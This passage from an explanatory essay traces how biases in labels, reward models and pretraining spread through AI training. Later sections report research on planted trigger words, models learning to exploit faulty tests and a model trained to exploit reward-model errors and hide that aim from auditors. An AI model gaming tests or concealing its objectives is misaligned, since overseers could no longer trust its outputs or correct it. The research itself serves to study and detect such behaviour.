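Ceccon and colleagues also found that in six of the eight settings with a fifth of the positive labels changed, omitting the group entirely gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so this finding is weaker. The unaltered datasets may also contain label bias, which would affect the test results.

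Biased labels can also make a worsening problem look like progress. Li and colleagues used census data in which about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned more than $50,000. To simulate true labels free of historical inequality, they relabeled enough women as earning more than $50,000 to match the men's rate. They then trained models on the original labels, adding examples one at a time with methods designed to reduce unfairness.

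As the number of examples grew, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the original labels but widened when measured against the simulated true ones. A model that predicted the original labels perfectly would show no gap on them, but it would be wrong about one woman in five and no men. Predictions also appeared more accurate for women than for men on the original labels, so a method that collects data for the group with less accurate predictions would have favoured men.

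Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real annotators' labels for offensive tweets. They chose the most biased annotator for each tweet, so the experiment shows what can happen in a bad case but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Reweighting the examples can correct label bias, but only with an assumption about the true labels. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model a labeller who stays as close to the truth as possible, measured by KL divergence, while showing a certain amount of bias. The result is

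probability of a biased label ∝ probability of the true label × exp(−λc),

where c describes which labels the bias affects and λ is its strength. The formula has the same form as the exact solution for penalised training, with the truth in place of the starting model. Suppose half of a group's applicants are qualified and the bias divides their odds of a positive label by 2.72. Only 27 percent then receive one. Counting each positive label 2.72 times restores the correct balance.

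To find λ, Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen standard of fairness, such as every group having the same rate of positive labels. In the hospital data, assuming equal rates would have increased the bias against Black patients, who had 1.90 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 1.20 for White patients. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those automatically identified, so equal rates would have reduced their share, although their health justified a large increase.

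### When the evaluator is itself learned

A reward model is both a trained model and an evaluator, so the same bias can be in the data of one model and the objective of another. The reward model learns from a dataset of prompts, answers and raters' choices. If the choices are biased, the developers can correct the dataset without changing how they train the reward model. For a language model trained against that reward model, the bias is in the objective, so more prompts will not remove it, but a different reward model might. The same is true of errors that the reward model acquired from unrepresentative answers or from its own starting model, because they also become part of b.

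*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the origins of reward-model biases by examining 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers used a format such as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn these rates into bonuses of 0.64 and 0.18 points. However, the formatted answers may simply have been better.

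They also retrained reward models with extra comparisons in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. After retraining, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5 percent of test pairs, down from 39.4 percent. New data can therefore reduce the biases, but this result doesn't show that the old data caused them.

Reward models trained on identical data can have different biases if they are built on different starting models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement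 and freedom. The starting models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each starting model, with the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A bias that fades as developers add data with the same labels comes from the starting model, not from the labels or the objective.

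More data did not always remove the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed greatly, possibly because the training method deliberately preserved some of the starting model's abilities. These tests used one-word answers, and they show that the reward models differ but not which is closer to what people value.

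### How the goblins entered the data

OpenAI's investigation of its models' frequent references to goblins shows how developers can trace a bias through these stages. It began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the check did not identify the cause.

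After goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's optional personalities. The Nerdy personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, and its rate per answer was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across the personalities. However, the Nerdy personality was instructed to use playful language, so those instructions, rather than training, could have caused the difference.

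OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the scores of outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with the words higher. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have tested this, but the company does not report doing so. Training should spread the word in either case, because the covariance formula requires only that answers containing it score higher.

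The shared network may not be the only reason goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, because OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, and developers then used answers like these as examples for further training. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. The company also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

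By this stage, a bias in the objective had become a bias in the data. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and a round of training with the biased reward multiplies the odds by 2.72, raising the rate to 2.7 in 1,000. If the developers train the next model to imitate these answers and use the same reward again, the rate reaches 7.3 in 1,000. If they remove the reward but keep the answers, the rate stays at 2.7 instead of returning to 1, because the next round starts from a model that already mentions goblins at the higher rate.

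OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI never offered a Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

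The old reward, the old examples or both could explain the rise in GPT-5.5. Removing both at once is a sensible remedy, but it cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, developers would have to train one model without the reward but with the examples, and another with the reward but without the examples.

### Testing where a bias comes from

The most direct test of an evaluator's influence is to train the same starting model against two evaluators, with everything else fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with pairs of rubrics, and Obermeyer and colleagues did the equivalent with labels. If the bias changes, the evaluator affects it, but if it stays the same, the evaluator may still be responsible, because both evaluators could have the same bias.

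A new evaluator can also introduce a new bias. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, strongly favoured long correct answers over incorrect ones but did no better than chance when the answers had their ordinary length. Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Replacing the old evaluator might shorten a model's answers and show that the old one had made them too long, but it would not show that the new one is unbiased. In Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, the change appeared in confidence, so a test of length alone would have missed it.

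Researchers can instead vary the starting model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as responding differently to a "90% survival rate" than to a "10% mortality rate".

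The models' overall patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither factor separates the models well, but the two factors ranked the same way in tests with two other pretrained models.

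Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can wrongly suggest that the fine-tuning data determined a bias. Itzhak and colleagues measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, in T5 and OLMo. The score was near zero in both pretrained models, and fine-tuning each on its own data took it to 0.50 in T5 and −0.32 in OLMo. When they swapped the data, most of the T5 models still had a positive score and most of the OLMo models a negative one. The direction of the bias therefore depended mainly on the pretrained model, even though the bias appeared only after fine-tuning.

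This design cannot separate the effects of the pretraining text from those of architecture and size, because the two pretrained models differ in all three. The fine-tuning used example answers without an evaluator, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning. Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another, so a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

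Another approach is to vary the optimisation pressure. In the example of the compliments, the exact solution gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (b − d)/β.

If developers train at several values of β and plot the log-odds against 1/β, the points should lie on a straight line. The line's height at 1/β = 0 is the starting model's contribution, and its slope is the net bonus.

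The slope reflects both bias and quality, so a feature that improves answers will also become more common as pressure increases. When scores vary among answers with the same feature, the line can bend or even change direction, as in the counterexample from Shapira and colleagues. A feature can also spread even if the evaluator does not favour it, because it accompanies good answers in the starting model, as the word "AI" did in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

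Scoring edited pairs addresses this last problem, because the edit changes the feature and is meant to keep the rest of the answer the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs.

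Reward models strongly preferred formatted answers, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Language model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time.

An edit can change more than its intended feature. In one example, the longer version of an answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and says that people "may" benefit, which makes it more specific and more cautious. The test also examines only the evaluator, so it cannot show whether a language model would produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

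Combining tests can cover some of these gaps. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models trained with and without human feedback to find words that the feedback-trained models use much more often. It then shows that people prefer texts with many of these words to texts with fewer. Together, the two results are stronger evidence that the feedback causes the overuse than either is alone. They don't show whether the preference comes from who the raters were or from the rating task, or whether the preference is a mistake.

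## Biases amplified by an evaluator that does not share them

Training usually makes a feature more common if the score favours it, but a feature can also become more common when the evaluator does not favour it. The alignment-tampering experiments of Hahm and colleagues, in which a model came to overuse the word "AI", show how this can happen. So if a model flatters more after training, its evaluator did not necessarily favour flattery.

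### A keyword planted in the better answers

Hahm and colleagues began with the language model Qwen2.5-7B and prompts from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of example answer. One kind was accurate and safe, with "AI" in every sentence after the first. The other told the user to do something harmful, with no warning and no use of "AI". After fine-tuning on both, the model tended to use "AI" in its good answers and leave it out of its bad ones. They tied this behaviour to prompts containing "can you", to imitate a hidden trigger. "AI" appeared in 42 percent of answers to those prompts and 12 percent of answers to others.

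They then built preference pairs in the usual way. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed each pair. As a check, 20 people chose the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4.1's pairs | People's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "AI" | Without | 41.2% | 36.1% |
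| Without | With "AI" | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| With "AI" | With "AI" | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Without | Without | 55.6% | 58.4% |

When only one of the two answers contained the word "AI", GPT-4.1 almost always preferred that answer because it was better. When the answers were otherwise similar, it usually chose the one without the word.

The pairs record which answer won but not why. The reward model that Hahm and colleagues fitted to them scored the version with "AI" higher in 77 percent of matched pairs, the opposite preference to that of the judge that labeled its training data. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the word's frequency from 19 to 100 percent, and best-of-16 raised it from 20 to 60 percent. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have concluded that the run had succeeded.

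The reward model's new preference for the word "AI" explains only a small part of its scores. In matched pairs, the version with the word scored 0.61 points higher on average. Among the planted model's own answers, those with the word scored 8.48 points higher. The comparison is rough because a different model wrote the matched pairs, but it suggests that most of the advantage came from the quality of the answers.

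Hahm and colleagues found the same effect with four public reward models that had not learned from the planted model's answers. In matched pairs, these models scored the version with "AI" higher only 13 to 30 percent of the time, but best-of-N with any of them still made the word more common. Skywork-Reward, for example, gave matched answers an average of 3.2 with the word and 7.7 without it, but gave the planted model's own answers −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without it.

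Further experiments varied the link between the word and quality. In the table, a "tampered" reward model is one trained on comparisons of the planted model's answers.

| Model that answers | Evaluator | Optimisation | Answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted link on all prompts, no trigger | Tampered reward model | Best-of-16 | 45% → 97% |
| Weak link | Tampered reward model | Best-of-16 | 11% → 33% |
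| Negligible link | Reward model trained the same way | Best-of-16 | No increase |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | Independent reward model | From best-of-4 to best-of-16 | 15.6% → 13.4% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | Tampered reward model | Reinforcement learning | 10.0% → 21.4% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | Tampered reward model | Reinforcement learning | 11.0% → 15.0% |

In the most informative control, the model still used the word, but its answers were about equally good with and without it. GPT-4.1 then slightly preferred answers without the word, and selection did not make the word more common. In these best-of-N experiments, the effect therefore required a link between the word and answer quality.

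A tampered reward model can also pass on a bias towards the word to ordinary models, which have no such link. These models inherited the bias from the reward model, even though the judge behind it was not biased towards the word. The increases are much smaller than in the planted model, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the runs started from different models and Hahm and colleagues measured the ordinary models at their peak win rate.

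### How an exact score can amplify an irrelevant feature

By the covariance theorem, training makes a feature more common if it accompanies high scores, whatever the reason. Leaving out noise, the gap in average score between answers with and without the feature has two parts:

gap in score = gap in quality + gap in bias.

A teacher might dislike green ink and take a point off every essay written in it. If the pupils who use green ink deserve 8 on average and the others deserve 5, the green-ink essays still average 7. A school that keeps the highest-scoring essays will end up with a higher proportion in green ink than it started with, despite the teacher's bias against it.

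Even a score with no error can amplify a model's bias, though the amplification may not last as optimisation continues. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are good and contain "AI", with a quality of 3. Another 79.9 percent are poor and lack the word, with a quality of 0. The remaining 0.1 percent are good and lack the word, with a quality of 3.5, because including the irrelevant word lowers quality by half a point. The table shows the exact solution for a score equal to quality, and then for a score that adds one point to answers containing the word.

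| β | Answers with "AI", exact score | Answers with "AI", biased score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 83% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 100% |

With the exact score, the word spreads at first because most good answers contain it, but under stronger pressure the few good answers without it displace the rest. With the biased score, the word never becomes less common. An evaluator's own preference may therefore matter most late in training, and the correlations in the starting model's answers may matter most early on.

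Real training may never reach the point where the word becomes less common, because it can reinforce good answers that lack the word only when the model produces them. If the model gives one such answer in a thousand, training has few chances to reinforce them. Hahm and colleagues used the independent reward models only for best-of-N, with N no higher than 16, so their results do not show whether much stronger optimisation against those evaluators would have removed the word.

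### Whether the source must lie in the reward

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. The keyword experiments are consistent with their theorem. In every case where best-of-N made the word more common and Hahm and colleagues reported the scores, answers with the word scored higher on average. The two papers do not conflict if a bias is "in the reward" whenever answers that show it score higher on average.

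An evaluator can amplify a bias it does not share, if sharing the bias means that adding the feature to an answer raises its score. Adding the word usually lowered the scores from the independent reward models, but selection still amplified the word's use. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed double rewriting, a test for this narrower, causal meaning, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used.

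Shapira and colleagues also attribute the difference in scores to the raters, interpreting positive average log-odds in favour of agreement as a systematic bias in the raters' preferences. The same measure applied to the word "AI" would almost certainly be positive for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 preferred answers without the word when other things were equal. The theorem still correctly predicts the direction of training, but a positive average does not by itself show that the raters are biased.

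The interpretation is safer for sycophancy than for a keyword, because endorsing a false belief in itself makes an answer worse. An agreeing answer might still score higher because it is warmer or clearer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. Separate raters would help if the raters' beliefs cause the sycophancy, but not if the model's agreeing answers are better written.

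Their proposed penalty would work in either case, since it depends only on the scores. In the planted model it would keep the word at its starting rate, but it would also limit how much the answers could improve, because most of the good ones contain the word. Hahm and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained against three reward models designed to resist spurious features.

| Reward model | Highest rate of "AI" | Highest win rate |
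|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM, which adds answers to other prompts as losing examples | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM, which discards information that does not help predict preferences | 59% | 64% |

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model also helped, but slowly. By then nearly all its answers contained "AI", so the word rarely distinguished the preferred answer from the other one. Over five rounds, the share of pairs with the word only in the preferred answer fell from 41 to 17 percent. Both the spread of the word and the improvement in quality were much slower in the fifth round.

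### How often the link arises without planting

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link into their model, using good and harmful answers that differed widely in quality. They leave open whether ordinary training produces the same effect. However, a small share of affected comparisons may be enough. When they mixed such pairs into Anthropic's data, the effect appeared once 5 percent of the pairs had the word only in the preferred answer.

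Surface features often accompany preferred answers in ordinary data. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for features that predict which answer is preferred in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and were essentially always preferred. They were presumably correct because they refused, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward the apology. Headings helped predict the preferred answer on factual questions, as did a lecturing opening on mathematics questions.

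Length is the best-documented example. According to Lamparth and colleagues, studies have repeatedly found that longer answers are over-represented among preferred ones, and one found that reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers in the data. Another study weakened the link between length and reward, but this lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Length therefore carries some information about quality, as "AI" did in the planted model.

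Jargon may be a closer natural parallel. In the Skywork comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than the one without. When the researchers added jargon to otherwise similar answers, people's preference for it was weaker than in the original data, while reward models trained on that data tended to favour it. Across all five features they edited, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Jargon may have accompanied better answers in the original data without being the reason people chose them. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice a feature more when an edit isolates it.

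Other features show no such link. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports correlations with human preference of 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers. A near-zero correlation across a whole dataset could still hide a strong one on a particular kind of prompt, much as Hahm and colleagues' trigger did, but these figures are evidence against the idea that every noticeable habit accompanies quality.

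These studies examine preference data and reward models, so they show that one condition for the effect is common. To show the whole effect in an ordinary model, researchers would also need to find that the model's better answers tend to have the feature, that the evaluator does not favour the feature itself, and that training makes the feature more common. OpenAI's goblin case comes close to showing this, but it is unclear whether the reward favoured the word or only the playful style around it.

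### Value leanings from the underlying language model

A reward model can also have preferences that come from neither its raters nor their comparisons. For example, Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models differ in their values. Christian and colleagues found this difference by *exhaustive token search*, in which they gave a reward model a question and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. This ranks all the tokens, so they did not have to choose which answers to test.

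They gave their ten reward models 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever. They then looked up the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classified as expressing *agency* (individual goals), such as "success" and "skills", or *communion* (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "friends".

Llama-based models favoured agency words more than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models favoured communion words more, but these relative preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A model that simply gave high scores to certain words would have favoured them for both questions. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Llama-based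 models still valued communion highly, so they leaned towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

The results were less consistent with a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. The pattern for words about care reversed between the best and the worst thing, as expected, but Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher for both. That difference may reflect each model's familiarity with the words more than its values.

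The underlying language models show the same split, even in versions that had received no training on preferences. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the exact solution in reverse, treating the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities as the score that would turn one model into the other. Raw log ratios give too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they used

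½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. If p is 10 percent and q is 40 percent, the result is 0.35. A token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger log ratio but a result of almost zero.

For a prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" was second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

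Training on more preference comparisons narrows the difference between the two kinds of reward model. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from two sources, the amount of data mattered much more than its source. During the run on 77,000 comparisons, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". This suggests the comparisons were correcting both models. But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the run, so extra passes over the same data would probably not have closed it.

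Developers often build the reward model from the same model family as the language model they are training, so the leaning can affect the language model twice. Suppose a starting model answers "freedom" three times as often as "love". If the reward model scores "freedom" β points higher, training raises the odds from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1. If it scores "love" higher by the same amount, training brings the odds close to even. In the first case, training amplifies a bias that the reward model shares but the raters may not. Christian and colleagues did not train language models against their reward models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

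### Learning to exploit tests from correct labels

A model can become more likely to cheat even when its evaluator judges every final answer correctly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. A program could pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as an exploit.

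The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it wrote exploits 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected the honest ones, and removed any remaining exploits with a judge and by hand. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests or replacing the prompt with one that did not encourage exploits. They call the second method *re-contextualisation*.

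Training with the original instruction made exploits less common. Re-contextualised training made them significantly more common than before on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on exploits alone. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that this comparison is uneven, because the ordinary training kept the instruction and so may have taught the model to exploit tests only when told to.

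The proposed explanation is that the labels covered only the final program, but training also reinforced the reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32 percent said the program should pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. One passage discussed a workaround for the faulty tests before arriving at the correct program. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think this way unprompted, and such thoughts could then lead to exploits.

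Invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose that under the instruction 56 percent of answers discuss the tests and half of those become exploits, which gives the observed 28 percent. Removing the exploits leaves 72 of every 100 answers, and 28 of those 72, or 39 percent, discuss the tests but are honest. Suppose also that without the instruction only 10 percent of answers discuss the tests and half of those become exploits, so the starting rate of exploits is 5 percent. If training raises the share of answers that discuss the tests to 39 percent, but half of those still become exploits, the rate rises to about 19 percent. If the model also learned the honest endings perfectly, the rate would be zero. The increase therefore depends on the model learning to discuss the tests faster than it learns to answer honestly after discussing them.

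This fits the results for other models. The same examples raised the rate of exploits in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already exploited tests often. Those two models may have had little left to learn about considering an exploit and more to learn from the honest endings. In every model, re-contextualised training still led to more exploits than training with the original instruction.

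Azarbal and colleagues also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from outputs that do not visibly express them. This usually requires both models to share a starting model. The difference between the two kinds of training also appeared in other models, so subliminal learning cannot easily explain all of it, but it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this directly, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed with commenters that doing so would be valuable. They had tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

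The experiment only partly weakens the claim that a correct score is enough. The labels were correct about the final answers but did not assess the reasoning behind them. The filtered examples were also unrepresentative, because they came from a prompt that encouraged the model to talk about exploits more than it otherwise would have. When the prompt stayed the same, correct labels did reduce exploits. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today, but they warn that any training procedure that leads a model to reason more about exploits could have a similar effect, however well the evaluator detects exploits.

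## Whether the model comes to aim at the score itself

The exact solution predicts which answers training makes more common, but not why a trained model gives them. A model that often compliments users may just have the habit, or it may aim to satisfy the evaluator's preferences. As with the long answers described earlier, telling the model that a new evaluator deducts points for compliments can help distinguish the two. A model that just has the habit should keep complimenting users, while one that aims at the score should stop at once.

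However, a model that aims to please users might also stop giving compliments, because it takes the new rule as a sign that users dislike them. A good test therefore has to make the evaluator's criteria conflict with the wishes of someone else the model might be following.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a capable model trained on reward won't necessarily come to want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning doesn't produce such agents by default.

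After a rewarded action, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that similar situations lead to similar actions. This strengthens the computations that produced the action. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is recognising rubbish and moving the arm, so training strengthens those computations. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was already having them.

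Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would end up binning less rubbish. A robot that already aims to bin rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it.

Turner thinks training can select models for high reward without producing models that aim at reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people do not generally take that as their aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges on the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Real agents don't, and training cannot reinforce an action that never occurs.

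Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning for language models. It is an argument against assuming that a trained model automatically adopts the score as its goal. It does not count against the reproduction or amplification of the evaluation function's biases, since both consist of reward reinforcing behaviour.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

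A model can also acquire a goal that neither its designers nor its evaluator favour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was correct, so the agent did not inherit a bias from it. The fault was in the training data, and levels with the coin in other places could have removed it, whereas more levels of the same kind would not have.

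This case supports Turner's claim that reward does not determine what a model aims at, but it gives less support to the claim that models rarely aim at reward. In the original levels, an agent would have earned the same reward whether it aimed to reach the right-hand end, collect the coin or raise the score. Reward therefore could not select among these aims, and the result depends on which one the network learns most easily. Running right is easy to learn for an agent that knows only the game. A language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so aiming at the score may be easier for it to learn.

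### How the dispute stands for language models

The original argument assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward that training could reinforce. Turner conceded in 2025 that this assumption overlooked what language models learn from text. On Turner's own account of reinforcement, training could strengthen a thought such as "the grader will like this" whenever it precedes a rewarded answer.

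Other critics reject more of the argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some agents choose actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, so they aim at reward by design. Critics add that a network trained only by reinforcing past actions can also come to plan this way internally. If so, knowing the training method is not enough to know what the network aims at.

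Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one. The prediction would fail only if a model chose reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings, without instructions to do so, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model could edit its own reward function but did so in well under 1 percent of trials.

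Exploiting a faulty test does not meet this standard. A programming model that writes the expected outputs into its code and the boat in CoastRunners both found unintended ways to score well, but neither has to be aiming at the score itself. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express that aim, or it might be loose wording for doing well or an imitation of how AI systems talk in the training text.

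Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the claim is. Adoption, as defined here, requires only that the model pursue whatever it believes the evaluator favours, whether for the sake of the score or for some further reason. The model need not tamper with anything.

### Fifty-two invented errors

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to aim at the score itself. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents, written like blog posts and academic papers, that presented the errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and left out the other five.

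The model also exploited the five held-out errors and new ones that the researchers introduced only during testing. Separate habits cannot easily explain this, because training had never rewarded those behaviours, and their only link to chocolate in recipes was the model's belief that reward models favour them all.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. After training on the same documents, the model answered each prompt several times, and a classifier counted the errors each answer exploited. The researchers then used DPO to favour the answers that exploited the most errors over those that exploited the fewest, leaving out any that involved the five held-out errors. The model still came to exploit the held-out errors more. When they instead trained the model to imitate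 only the high-scoring answers, the behaviour did not carry over to the held-out errors.

The reason for this difference is uncertain. One possibility is that two answers to the same prompt differed mainly in how highly a reward model would supposedly score them, so training on pairs taught the model what the preferred answers had in common. A model trained only on the high-scoring answers can imitate them as a collection of unrelated habits.

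Sheshadri and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the model exploited different errors and when it read the documents about them. This suggests a common mechanism, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the pattern also appeared in response to chemistry and other technical text.

The experiments are less informative about ordinary training because the researchers deliberately taught the model about errors that it would normally have to discover. They then rewarded it for exploiting dozens of errors that the documents had already presented as a group, whereas in CHERRL the model had to find a single bonus by trial and error. The documents also discussed AI systems that exploit reward-model errors, so the model may have learned to act like those systems. Reading the documents cannot be the whole explanation, because in the replication the held-out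 behaviours became more common during the later preference training. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a model can adopt its evaluator's supposed preferences as an aim, but not of how often this happens when nobody describes the evaluator's errors to the model.

### What the auditors could find

Anthropic also tested whether investigators could uncover the aim. The researchers trained the model not to reveal it, then gave the model to four teams that did not know how it had been trained. After an open investigation, each team received an example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly blamed reward-model errors and identified all 52. Only those three had access to a sample of the training data.

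The documents about reward models were a very small part of the data, but a team that found them had nearly the whole answer. One researcher on the most successful team found them in 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The researcher prompted the model with a phrase about potentially concerning behaviour in AI systems and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the data for text similar to that phrase worked equally well.

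The tool was more useful when the investigator started from a recipe with misplaced chocolate. A search for similar text found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

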